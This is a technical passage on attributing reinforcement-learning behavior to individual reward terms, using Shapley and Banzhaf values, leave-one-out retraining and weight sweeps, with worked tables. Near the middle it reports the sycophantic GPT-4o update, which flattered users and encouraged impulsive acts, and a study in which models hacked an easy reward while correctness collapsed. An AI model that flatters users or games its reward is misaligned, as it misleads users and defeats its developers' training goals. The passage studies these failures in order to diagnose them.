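Format changes no rate, so we can drop it from the calculation without affecting the other shares. That leaves three terms and eight sets.

| Terms used in training | Log-odds of a short answer | v: rate of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0% |
| Brevity | 3 | 95.3% |
| User rating | 3 | 95.3% |
| Completeness | −1 | 26.9% |
| Brevity and user rating | 6 | 99.8% |
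| Brevity and completeness | 2 | 88.1% |
| User rating and completeness | 2 | 88.1% |
| All three | 5 | 99.3% |

The three terms can be added in six orders. Each row below gives the change in percentage points as each term is added, and the changes in each row sum to 49.3, apart from rounding.

| Order of joining | Brevity | User rating | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, rating, completeness | 45.3 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
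| Brevity, completeness, rating | 45.3 | 11.3 | −7.2 |
| Rating, brevity, completeness | 4.5 | 45.3 | −0.4 |
| Rating, completeness, brevity | 11.3 | 45.3 | −7.2 |
| Completeness, brevity, rating | 61.2 | 11.3 | −23.1 |
| Completeness, rating, brevity | 11.3 | 61.2 | −23.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 29.8 | 29.8 | −10.2 |

A developer who used only the first order would give brevity ten times as much credit as user rating, though the two terms are identical. Experiments that add reward terms one at a time have this weakness. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026), for example, adds the components of a currency-trading agent's reward one after another. Performance falls at the second version, recovers over the next three, drops at the sixth and peaks at the seventh. The paper attributes this pattern to interaction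 among the components. The drops could have come at other steps if the order had been different, so a drop at one step doesn't show that the component added there is harmful in general.

The averages also differ considerably from the leave-one-out results of 11.3, 11.3 and −0.4, and the gap widens as terms become more redundant. If brevity and user rating each gave the short answer an advantage of 10, removing either one and retraining would have almost no effect, but each would have a Shapley value of 28.9 points.

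We can measure the redundancy directly by asking how much less two terms achieve together than the sum of what they achieve separately:

interaction = v(both) − v(brevity only) − v(rating only) + v(neither)

Without completeness, the interaction is 99.8 − 95.3 − 95.3 + 50.0, or −40.8 points. With completeness in all four sets, it is −49.9. A negative interaction means that the terms are redundant, and a positive one means that each has a larger effect when the other is present. Brevity and completeness have a positive interaction even though they favor different answers, because completeness lowers the rate and leaves brevity more room to raise it.

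Interaction between terms depends on the scale of the measure. In log-odds, the value of every set is the sum of its terms' contributions, so all interactions are zero and the Shapley values are 3, 3 and −1, the same as the leave-one-out results. The redundancy is still real, because users encounter rates of short answers, not log-odds.

Shapley values divide credit, and can mislead a developer who treats them as predictions of what removing a term would do. Completeness has a share of −10.2 points, mostly because of its effect in rewards without brevity or user rating to counteract it. Removing it from the actual reward would raise the rate of short answers by only 0.4 points. The Shapley value averages this effect with the effects of removing the term from rewards with fewer terms, which the developer may never intend to use.

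### The choice of v

The formula doesn't require v to measure behavior. The table below splits three different quantities among the reward terms for the same two-answer model. The middle column scores each retrained policy by the full reward. The last column involves no retraining and counts only the reward that the policy trained on all four terms gets from the terms in S.

| Term | Rate of short answers (points) | Full reward earned by the retrained policy | Reward from the terms in S, policy unchanged |
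|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Brevity | 29.8 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| User rating | 29.8 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| Completeness | −10.2 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Total | 49.3 | 2.47 | 15.97 |

The last column divides credit for the score among the reward terms. Format gets nearly two thirds and completeness gets a small positive share, but a developer who used these shares to explain the short answers would be wrong about both terms. The first two columns agree on the proportions only because this model makes only one choice. In a larger model, a term could strongly affect a behavior that has no effect on the reward.

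Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found the same confusion in work on state features, the pieces of information an agent observes. Researchers had tried to explain an agent by computing Shapley values for its value function, which predicts future return. One counterexample is a small grid in which the best move is north from every square. Knowing its vertical coordinate doesn't affect the agent's behavior or success, because it would go north anyway. But the coordinate does improve the prediction of return, so it has a Shapley value of −0.5 in one of the starting squares, where the true return is 8 and the average over all squares is 8.5.

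Their tic-tac-toe example shows the opposite error. The opponent has two marks in a row, so the agent must block. Both marks affect the choice of move, but all nine squares have a Shapley value of zero because an optimal player always draws against this opponent, so the predicted return is the same on every board. In both examples, the calculation removes a feature from the value function's input but doesn't measure how the agent would act if it couldn't see that feature. The last column of the table has the same problem because the policy never changes.

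Explaining behavior and explaining performance are different tasks too. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, with both routes equally short. The sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to the agent's performance. The corresponding precaution for reward terms is to fix m before computing any shares and report it with them.

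### Two terms and four policies

With two reward terms, calculating Shapley values requires no more training than leave-one-out retraining does. Retraining without one term produces the policy trained on the other term alone, and the policy for the empty set already exists. Some papers therefore include all the numbers needed to calculate the Shapley values, but not the values themselves.

*FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a pair of AirPods into their case, a task with eight stages. The reward had a progress term for the estimated fraction of the task completed, a bonus for reaching each new stage, and a terminal term for overall success. The paper compared training with both, either or neither of the first two terms, and kept the terminal term throughout.

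| Terms besides the terminal one | Completed the first two stages (case open) | Completed all eight stages |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and stage bonus | 96% | 92% |
| Stage bonus only | 96% | 80% |
| Progress only | 96% | 76% |
| Neither | 80% | 60% |

For all eight stages, progress adds 16 points when it joins first and 12 when it joins last, so its Shapley value is 14. The stage bonus adds 20 when it joins first and 16 when it joins last, so its value is 18. The interaction is only −4 points, so the terms are close to additive. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives similar values, 12 for progress and 16 for the stage bonus.

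Removing either term alone leaves the rate of opening the case at 96%, but removing both lowers it to 80%. Leave-one-out retraining therefore assigns no influence to either term, while the Shapley value assigns 8 percentage points to each. Without both terms, the robot often skipped the earbuds and put the closed case straight into its final place. Shi and colleagues explain that the terminal term doesn't distinguish an unopened case from one that the robot has filled and closed again. Either of the other terms is apparently enough to distinguish them.

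These percentages are too imprecise to rank the terms. If each percentage comes from 25 attempts, as in the paper's main comparison, the 95% intervals for the 14-point and 18-point shares both extend about 16 points either side, without counting variation between training runs. The two shares differ by 4 points, which is one attempt out of 25.

*DPEPO* (2026) is an example of the opposite kind of interaction. It describes a language-model agent that explores several copies of an environment in parallel, with one reward for varying its actions and another for varying the states it reaches. On science tasks of familiar types but with new details, the agent succeeded 66.5% of the time with both rewards, 63.6% with only the action reward, 62.8% with only the state reward, and 65.7% with neither. Each reward alone made the agent worse, and both together made it slightly better. In leave-one-out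 retraining, the action reward seems to contribute 3.7 points and the state reward 2.9, but removing both lowers the success rate by only 0.8 points.

The Shapley values are 0.8 points for the action reward and zero for the state reward. The state reward's zero is the average of marginal contributions of −2.9 and +2.9, whereas a term like format gets zero because it never matters. A developer should look at the marginal contributions before concluding that a term is inert. The differences here may be due to chance, since the table has no intervals. The paper also says the agent with neither reward declined the most, though it did better than the agents with only one reward on all three sets of science tasks.

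### Cost and noise

The number of sets doubles with every added term. With one seed per set, four terms need 15 training runs, and the fourteen terms of the quadruped reward in *CARO* would need 16,383.

A developer can train fewer policies by sampling orders at random instead of going through all of them. Each sampled order requires a policy for every step, except that all orders share the full-reward policy. The number of orders needed depends on how much a term's contribution varies between them. Brevity's contribution has a standard deviation of 21.6 points across the six orders, so estimating it to within 5 points would take about 72 random orders. For a reward with fourteen terms and similar variation, that would require more than 900 training runs.

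Running each order along with its reverse can improve the estimate a great deal. A term that joins early in one joins late in the other, so its largest and smallest contributions tend to fall in the same pair. In the two-answer model, the average for brevity is 28.3 points in two of the three pairs and 32.8 in the third, so any single pair comes within about 3 points of the true value of 29.8. For fourteen terms, one pair needs 27 runs, compared with 15 for leave-one-out retraining with one seed. The contributions may not average out as well when terms interact in more complicated ways.

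These estimates also vary with the random seed. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) studied this problem for training examples instead of reward terms. It estimated the value of 20 images, five of them mislabeled, to an image classifier, and repeated the calculation five times with different seeds. The rankings from different repetitions were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values. A single image changes a classifier so little that noise can easily be larger than its effect. Reward terms usually have much larger effects, so their rankings should be more reliable.

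Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed in the 1960s to measure voting power. It gives every set equal weight instead of every order:

βi = average of v over the sets with term i − average of v over the sets without it

For the two-answer model, this gives 30.5 points each for brevity and user rating, −9.5 for completeness and 0 for format. The values add up to 51.6 instead of 49.3 because the Banzhaf value satisfies every axiom except efficiency. Wang and Jia argue that this is a small loss when the goal is to rank the players.

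In return, the Banzhaf value's ranking of the terms is more robust to errors in v. "Data Banzhaf" defines a safety margin as the smallest error in v that could reverse the order of two clearly distinguishable players, and proves that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any method in a broad class that includes Shapley values and leave-one-out. The Shapley value is less robust because it puts much of its weight on a few very small and very large sets, so a single unlucky training run on one of them can change it a lot. The Banzhaf value also makes efficient use of a limited number of training runs, since every trained policy counts toward the estimate for every term.

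With only a few terms, Banzhaf values are only slightly more precise than Shapley values. Suppose the rate of short answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a developer trains one policy for each of the 15 nonempty sets of four terms. The standard error is 2.6 points for a Shapley value and 2.4 for a Banzhaf value. If the developer instead uses the 15 runs for leave-one-out retraining, with three seeds for each of the five versions of the reward, the standard error is 4.1 points. Training on every set is a reasonable use of compute for a small reward, especially since the developer can also use the same runs to measure interactions between terms.

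### Other players

Reinforcement learning researchers have computed Shapley values for many kinds of player, but no published study appears to have used reward terms as the players. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses state features, as do Beechey and colleagues. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) use the agents in a team. *SCAR* (2025) divides the reward for a text among its segments, and *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides a reward among several candidate answers.

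The computation needed to evaluate v probably explains much of this. Evaluating v for one set of reward terms takes a training run. It takes only two simulated conversations in Feng, Jiang and colleagues' *SAVOIR* (2026), where the players are a language model's utterances in a negotiation or another social conversation. To compute v(S), *SAVOIR* deletes the utterances that are not in S, along with the replies to them, runs the conversation to its end twice, and averages the scores. It does this for up to 200 sets per conversation and uses the resulting Shapley values to train a reward model.

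More closely related work divides credit among sources of training data. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) consider nine collections of human or model preferences between pairs of responses. Training a language model on every combination would take 511 runs. The researchers prove that if training on one source after another reaches the exact optimum each time, every source adds a fixed amount to the relative log-probability of any two responses. Nine models, each trained on one source, are then enough to reconstruct how every combination would score a given response.

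Real training does not reach the optimum, so they compared the reconstructions with models actually trained on three, six or nine sources. The discrepancies were never more than twice the typical difference between runs that varied only in their seed. Reward terms add up in the same way at the optimum of a reward with a KL penalty, as the log-odds of the two-answer model illustrate. It may therefore be possible to approximate retrained policies with less compute than retraining takes.

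### Objections

Half of all sets of reward terms lack the term for the task itself. A robot trained only on penalties for effort and jerky motion can do no better than stand still, and it is unclear what we learn from such a policy. For example, a robot that never walks never stumbles, so the Shapley value will give the term for walking speed much of the credit for stumbling. This is correct but uninformative, because a robot has to walk in order to stumble.

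One remedy is to keep the task term in every set, as Shi and colleagues did with terminal success. The shares then add up to the difference between a policy trained on the task alone and one trained on the full reward. If we treat completeness as the task in the two-answer model, the baseline falls from 50% to 26.9%, and brevity and user rating each receive 36.2 percentage points.

The objection is also weaker for a language model that is competent before reinforcement learning. *MCP Bridge* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for choosing the right tool and another for the format of the request. The model trained on the format reward alone reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken choices) of 67.1%, compared with 67.4% for the full reward. Each score is the best from several learning algorithms, and the best algorithm differed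 between the two rewards, so the gap does not cleanly estimate the tool term's influence. But the policy trained without that term was clearly still meaningful.

Another problem is that the shares depend on how the developer divides the reward into terms. If brevity and user rating are the only terms and each has an advantage of 10, each gets 25 of the 50 points. If the developer rewrites brevity as two identical terms with an advantage of 5 each, the reward and the trained policy stay the same, but the two halves of brevity get 33.1 points between them and user rating gets 16.9. The effect is smaller with the original sizes of 3, where splitting brevity raises its total from 29.8 to 31.7. Leave-one-out results for the unsplit terms would not change.

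This matters in robotics, where engineers often use several penalties for closely related kinds of rough motion. They can group these and treat each group as one player, which also reduces the number of training runs. The grouping should reflect the decision the engineers are making. If they would only remove the smoothness penalties together, they don't need a separate share for each.

Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline, so a statement such as "brevity accounts for 60% of the change" is incomplete unless the baseline is given. For a robot that learns from scratch, the empty set of reward terms corresponds to a randomly initialized network, whose behavior reflects little more than the initialization. Shi and colleagues' robot had two plausible baselines: a policy that only imitated human demonstrations, which succeeded 64% of the time, and the policy trained with just the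 terminal term, which succeeded 60% of the time. Starting from imitation would make the terminal term a player, and its contribution when added first would be −4 points, a difference of only one attempt out of 25.

### GPT-4o and sycophancy

When a company updates a deployed model, the natural baseline is the previous version. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

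OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on reward signals from various sources, weighted differently. The company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. The update discussed in the post included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

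According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but combined they may have contributed to sycophancy. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can have a large effect together, even if they don't affect each other directly. In an invented example, a model gives sycophantic answers 1.8% of the time, and each of three changes adds 1.5 to the log-odds of such an answer. Any one change raises the rate to 7.6%, which a general test of quality could easily miss. All three together raise it to 62%, an increase of 60 percentage points, although the separate increases add up to only 17.

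In OpenAI's explanation, a new signal also reduces the effect of an existing one. Weights that must sum to one can cause this, as can GRPO's normalization, but OpenAI does not specify how it happened in GPT-4o. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies the effect of an added term under controlled conditions, combining a reward for correct answers with an easier one, such as a bonus for staying under a length limit. Across several models, tasks and ways of combining the rewards, the model came to earn the easier reward almost every time while its correctness collapsed and the total reward kept rising. These experiments make OpenAI's account more plausible, but they don't involve sycophancy or user ratings.

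OpenAI supports its account by describing the changes and its tests before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users liked the new model, although some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI doesn't report the weights of the reward signals, sycophancy scores for the old and new models, or results from training without the user-feedback signal. Its release process also didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy at the time. So although the changes "looked beneficial individually", one of them might have caused most of the sycophancy by itself without anyone measuring it.

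To tell these possibilities apart, OpenAI would need a sycophancy score for a model with each subset of the changes. The three changes it names have eight subsets, which means eight models. The update also contained other changes, which the researchers would have to hold fixed or treat as further players. Without those other changes, the models from before and after the update would be two of the eight.

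## Policies trained for many weightings

Leave-one-out retraining and Shapley values treat each reward term as either present or absent. A developer can also raise or lower a term's weight, and setting it to zero removes the term. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning train policies for many weightings of the same terms, usually because they don't know in advance which trade-off their users will want. For attribution, each of these policies is a counterfactual that shows what the agent would have learned with different weights.

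Most developers try only a few weightings. They train a policy, watch it, adjust the weights and train again until the behavior is acceptable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "semi-blind manual process" and warns that outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. For example, doubling the reward for a power plant's output may not double its average output.

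### Returns as a vector

Let Vi be a policy's expected return from term ri alone, before multiplying by the weight wi. A policy then has a vector of returns, V = (V1, …, Vn), and its total return is the weighted sum w1·V1 + … + wn·Vn. Suppose a reward has two terms whose weights sum to one, and an agent can learn only three policies.

| Policy | Return from term 1 | Return from term 2 | Total when term 1 has weight w |
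|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

One policy dominates another if it returns at least as much from every term and more from at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and here it contains all three. Each is best for some weighting: C for w up to 0.4, B for w between 0.4 and 0.6, and A for w from 0.6 upwards.

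Some policies on a Pareto front are not best for any weighting. If B returned 4 from each term, neither A nor C would dominate it, but for every weighting one of them would have a total of at least 5. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company that can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site to serve both kinds of client, but if it is poor enough, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable, so a sweep over weights would never produce a policy that chooses it.

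### The best return and its derivatives

Let V*(w) be the highest total return that any policy can achieve with weights w. Each policy's total return is linear in the weights, and V* is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. In the example, V* falls from 10 to 6 as w goes from 0 to 0.4, stays flat until 0.6 and then rises back to 10.

The slope of V* has a simple meaning. Take the best policy at w and raise the weight of term i by a small amount h. If the agent keeps the same policy, its total rises by h·Vi, and retraining can only improve on that:

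V*(w with wi raised by h) ≥ V*(w) + h·Vi

The inequality also holds when h is negative, so wherever V* has a well-defined slope in weight i, that slope equals Vi, the return that the best policy gets from term i. A KL penalty doesn't affect the argument, because the penalty depends on the policy but not on the weights.

The slope is a fact about the score. Influence on behavior shows up in how the returns change as the weights change, which is the second derivative of V* where it exists:

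∂²V*/∂wi² = ∂Vi/∂wi ≥ 0

Convexity is what makes this at least zero. If training reaches the optimum, raising a term's weight can never reduce the return from that term. The mixed derivatives are symmetric, so a small increase in the weight of brevity changes the return from completeness by as much as an equal increase in the weight of completeness changes the return from brevity. For a language model with a KL penalty of strength β, the second derivatives equal the covariances between the terms across the model's responses, divided by β. The model with two answers has these values:

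| Term | Slope of V* (return from the term) | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 10.00 | 0 |
| Brevity | 2.98 | 0.060 |
| User rating | 2.98 | 0.060 |
| Completeness | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Format has by far the largest slope but a second derivative of zero, since both answers earn it equally.

The second derivative is a local measure, and it can badly understate the effect of removing a term. At full weight, the rate of short answers changes by 2.0 percentage points per unit of brevity's weight. Extrapolating that slope to zero predicts that removing brevity would lower the rate by 2.0 points, but it actually lowers it by 11.3. As the weight rises from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, the rate goes from 88.1% to 94.0%, 97.1%, 98.6% and 99.3%, so more than half of brevity's influence comes from the first quarter of its weight. To measure a term's influence from a sweep, a developer has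 to add up the changes over the whole range from zero to full weight.

Because returns can miss changes in behavior, the developer still has to compute m for each policy in the sweep.

### Flat stretches and jumps

With three policies, V* is made of straight segments, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the two corners, where it doesn't exist. Suppose a developer raises the weight of term 1 from just above 0.4 to just below 0.6. Policy B stays optimal and gets 6 from each term, so term 1's share of the reward rises from about 40% to about 60% with no change in behavior. Raising the weight slightly above 0.6 makes policy A optimal. The return from term 1 jumps from 6 to 10, and the return from term 2 drops from 6 to 0.

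Along a flat stretch, a term's exact weight doesn't matter, which is useful to know before tuning it. The term can still influence the policy. If the developer removes term 1 anywhere in that stretch, the agent learns C instead of B.

A KL penalty turns the jumps into steep slopes. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give responses A, B and C, and β is 0.1. The probability of B is then 0.7% when w is 0.35, 50% when w is 0.4 and 99.3% when w is 0.45. A coarse grid of weights could skip the range where this change happens.

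Convexity helps a developer decide where to train next. Policies A and C, trained for weights of 1 and 0, each earn a total of 10 at those weights. V* at 0.5 is therefore at most 10, but A and C achieve only 5 there. The gap justifies another run, which finds B. At 0.4, the straight line between the known values at 0 and 0.5 gives an upper bound of 6.8. B already achieves 6 there, so another run could gain at most 0.8. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use bounds like this one to choose weightings for language models. On a task with four reward terms, their algorithm trained 11 or 12 policies instead of one for each of 14,911 weightings, and kept five.

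That guarantee concerns total return, so policies that behave differently can count as equally good. A and B tie when w is 0.6, so a set containing only one of them would be just as good by this standard. Different weightings can also produce nearly the same behavior. When Kim and colleagues asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave nearly the same response as weights of 0 and 1, so one of the three policies in an evenly spaced sweep was a near duplicate. Weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 gave a different response.

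### A sweep of the length weight

*GDPO* trains DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). It keeps the weight of correctness at 1 and tests four weights for length. In a second version of the experiment, a short response earns the length reward only if the answer is also correct. The table gives the percentage of responses over the limit on AIME, a set of competition problems. The original model went over the limit on 85.6% of its AIME responses.

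| Length weight | Plain reward: GRPO | Plain reward: GDPO | Conditional reward: GRPO | Conditional reward: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

With the plain reward, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed the violation rate, and only 0.25 had a visible effect. This is a real example of the flat stretch. Based on the paper's averages over five test sets, halving the weight under GRPO reduced the length term's share of the reward from 59% to 42%. The violation rate was 0.9% at both weights.

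The researchers' explanation is that keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem. A small calculation suggests why conditioning helps. Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time with a long response and 25% of the time with a short one. With the plain reward, a long response earns 0.40 on average, while a short one earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 even at the lowest weight, 0.25, so the short one earns more at all four weights. With the conditional reward, a short response earns 0.25·(1 + weight), which is less than 0.40 at weights of 0.25 and 0.5 and more at 0.75 and 1, so which length earns more now depends on which of the four weights is used. GRPO's normalization may also play a part, since the length weight cancels whenever all the answers in a group are equally correct.

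The conditional reward made behavior follow the weights, but not smoothly. Under GDPO, nearly all of the change on AIME came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75. The paper reports no repeated runs for the sweep, so the small steps may be noise. If AIME's 30 problems each had 16 responses, the step from 2.1% to 2.5% is a difference of two responses.

The sweep also omits a weight of zero, so it doesn't measure the length term's full influence. If training on correctness alone left the violations near 85.6%, most of that influence would lie between weights of 0 and 0.25. It might not, because the researchers capped training responses at 8,000 tokens, and the cap alone discourages long answers.

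Saturation can also reduce the effect of other changes to the reward weights. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights during training. On a tool-calling task, this sped up the early phase but barely changed the final level of either reward. The paper attributes the small final difference to both rewards having largely reached their ceilings by then.

### Removing stretches of behavior

A policy may balance two reward terms by mixing different behaviors. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to identify which of these behaviors matter for the trade-off. They start with a trained agent that takes the weights as an input. For each of three weightings, they record 25 episodes, cut them into overlapping 20-step segments, and cluster similar segments. They then train one small policy to imitate all the recordings, and further small policies that each imitate the recordings with one cluster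 left out. A cluster scores highly if leaving it out raises one term's return and lowers the other's, since a drop in both might only mean that the imitating policy had too little data.

One of their agents is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with one reward for speed and another for saving energy. At equal weights, leaving out cluster 0 raised the imitator's return from speed by 34% and lowered its return from energy by 15%. Leaving out cluster 2 lowered speed by 29% and raised energy by 11%. Images of the segments fit these figures, with short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in cluster 2. (The paper's discussion at one point credits cluster 0 with driving speed, which contradicts its own table.)

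This method removes behavior from the training data, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes a term from the reward. A developer can use it to learn that the slow hops save energy, but not that the agent hops because of the energy term. Like other single removals, it can also miss causes that are redundant. With more weight on speed, leaving out any one of six clusters changed both returns by less than 5%, perhaps because the agent could learn the same gait from the other five.

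The imitators are another source of error. For a simulated swimmer with most of its reward weight on saving energy, the imitator trained on all the recordings had a return from distance 36% higher than that of the agent it was meant to copy. Leaving out a cluster of recordings changed the imitator's return from distance by 5% to 28%, less than this initial mismatch. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on close imitation.

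### One policy that takes the weights as input

Training a separate policy for every weighting takes a lot of compute, so most recent work on language models looks for substitutes. Tests of these methods usually compare how much of the space of possible returns their fronts cover. Attribution needs stronger evidence, because two methods can reach the same returns with different behavior.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, state the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward each response using those weights. After training, a developer can try a new weighting by editing the prompt. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model listed some if the prompt put full weight on helpfulness, added advice about licenses and local laws if the weights were equal, and refused if the prompt put full weight on harmlessness.

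Covering eleven weightings took 8.95 GPU hours with this method and 101.94 with eleven separate runs. The single policy's front matched or exceeded that of the separate policies. Where it exceeded theirs, the separate runs had not all reached the optimum for their weights, so they were an imperfect benchmark. *One Model for All* (2026) also trains a single policy with reinforcement learning and reports better results than merging separately trained models.

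The answer depends on which weightings the policy was trained on. When Lee and colleagues drew them mostly from the middle of the range, the policy traded off harmlessness and helpfulness well, but its front for humor against helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more from the extremes recovered it. Their own method keeps shifting the draws toward the weightings where the current policy performs worst. If behavior doesn't respond to a weight, a developer should therefore check whether the policy was trained enough at that weight before concluding that the term has no effect.

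The policy's ability to follow prompts for new objectives, which the paper presents as a strength, also makes attribution harder. A policy trained on one pair of objectives covered most of the range for another pair when the researchers changed only the prompt, even though that pair included an objective it had never received reward for. The same prompts barely changed the original model's behavior, so the policy had evidently learned to act on whatever objectives the prompt names. When its behavior changes because the prompt sets humor to 0%, the cause may be the instruction as much as the reward for humor. Even at a weight of zero, the policy uses parameters shaped by training at other weights, so it isn't the policy that training without the term would have produced.

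### Merging trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one specialist per reward term, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters. With two terms, the merged model has parameters λ·θ1 + (1 − λ)·θ2, where θ1 and θ2 are the specialists' parameters and λ is an adjustable coefficient. This takes two training runs however many weightings the developer wants to examine. The method relies on the empirical finding that models trained from the same pretrained network tend to stay close enough for weighted averages of their parameters to work well too.

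They compared the merged models with policies retrained for many weightings, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better. The merged models scored 0.367 and the retrained ones 0.340 on summaries of news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts. The two methods were close, at least in the returns they achieved.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how averaging can go wrong. Let a model have two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

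r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists end up at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so merging them equally gives (2, 0), where the mean reward is −3.5. The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), where the mean reward is −2.6. The second reward falls off four times as steeply in y, so it should have more influence on y, but averaging the two endpoints ignores steepness. A developer who used the merged model as a counterfactual would therefore underestimate the second term's influence on y. Xie and colleagues reduce the error by training each specialist on a mixture that favors one term. With 60/40 mixtures, the merged point is about (2, −0.58).

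More recent results also suggest that the specialists matter as much as the merging rule. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) finds, in experiments limited to supervised fine-tuning, that merging models trained on single objectives often produces sharp trade-offs or a collapse of distinct modes, and that training each one on a mixture helps. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, combined four specialists by training a new model to imitate them. Their method kept about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and in the correctness of their reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. It does this by giving some rewards strict priority over others, so the combined model does not show what a weighted sum would have produced.

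### Combining policies word by word

Specialists can also stay separate until the model writes its answer. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) starts from the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty. If pi is the optimal policy for term i alone, then log pi equals log π0 + ri/β plus a constant. The optimal policy for the whole reward is therefore

log π = log π0 + w1·(log p1 − log π0) + … + wn·(log pn − log π0) + constant

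Each specialist contributes its change from the starting model to a sum, and removing a term means leaving out its specialist's change. One run for each term is then enough to reconstruct the policy for every subset of terms, as with the nine collections of preferences that Tamine and colleagues studied. The reconstructed policies provide all the leave-one-out results and Shapley values.

The formula is exact for whole responses, but the practical method combines the specialists' probabilities one token at a time, which can give very different results. Suppose a response starts with one of two equally likely words, "yes" or "no". After "yes", the model is equally likely to continue in a way that earns (10, 0) from the two terms or a way that earns (0, 10). After "no", the only continuation earns (6, 6). With equal weights of 0.5 and β = 1, the optimal policy starts with "no" 73% of the time,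 because the weighted total is 6 after "no" and 5 after "yes". But each specialist almost always starts with "yes", because it can then continue in the way its own term rewards. Combining their probabilities for the first word therefore gives "no" only 3.5% of the time. The errors should be largest where the best compromise differs from what every specialist would do, as with policy B.

In Xie and colleagues' tests of helpfulness against harmlessness, this method and plain merging covered similar areas (1.08 and 1.06, where higher is better), while merging specialists trained on mixtures reached 1.24. These figures aren't compared with results from retrained policies, so they don't show how close any method came to the true counterfactual.

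### Reweighting samples

The same formula allows an estimate without further training. To estimate how a policy would behave without the brevity reward, a developer can sample responses from the trained policy and weight each one by exp(−r/β), where r is the response's brevity reward. The weighted rate of short answers estimates the rate if the policy were retrained without that reward.

In the two-answer model, a thousand samples contain about 993 short answers and 7 long ones. Weighting each short answer by e⁻³, or about 0.05, gives an estimate close to the true 88.1%. But the estimate depends heavily on how many long answers are drawn. A set of a thousand samples with four long answers would give 92.5%, and one with nine would give 84.6%. When both brevity and user rating are removed, the same two sets give 38% and 21%, while the true rate is 26.9%.

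Researchers don't seem to have tested this shortcut against retraining, and it should fail for many real models. It assumes that training reached the optimum and that the algorithm used the rewards as given, which GRPO does not. It also can't reveal a response that the trained policy never produces. The shortcut is useless when the KL penalty is weak. With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in reward changes a response's weight by a factor of 22,000. A developer can check for this problem by counting how many responses carry most of the weight, and should retrain if only a handful do.

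## Each term's share of the total reward

Most training code already logs the average value of every reward term, so a developer can calculate what fraction of the reward comes from each one without any new runs. A term's share of reward is

share of term i = average of |wi·ri| / sum of the averages of |wj·rj| over all terms j

The table sets these shares beside the results of retraining for the two-answer model.

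| Term | Share before training | Share after training | Influence (points) | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.1% | 62.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Brevity | 11.1% | 18.7% | 11.3 | 29.8 |
| User rating | 11.1% | 18.7% | 11.3 | 29.8 |
| Completeness | 3.7% | 0.04% | −0.4 | −10.2 |

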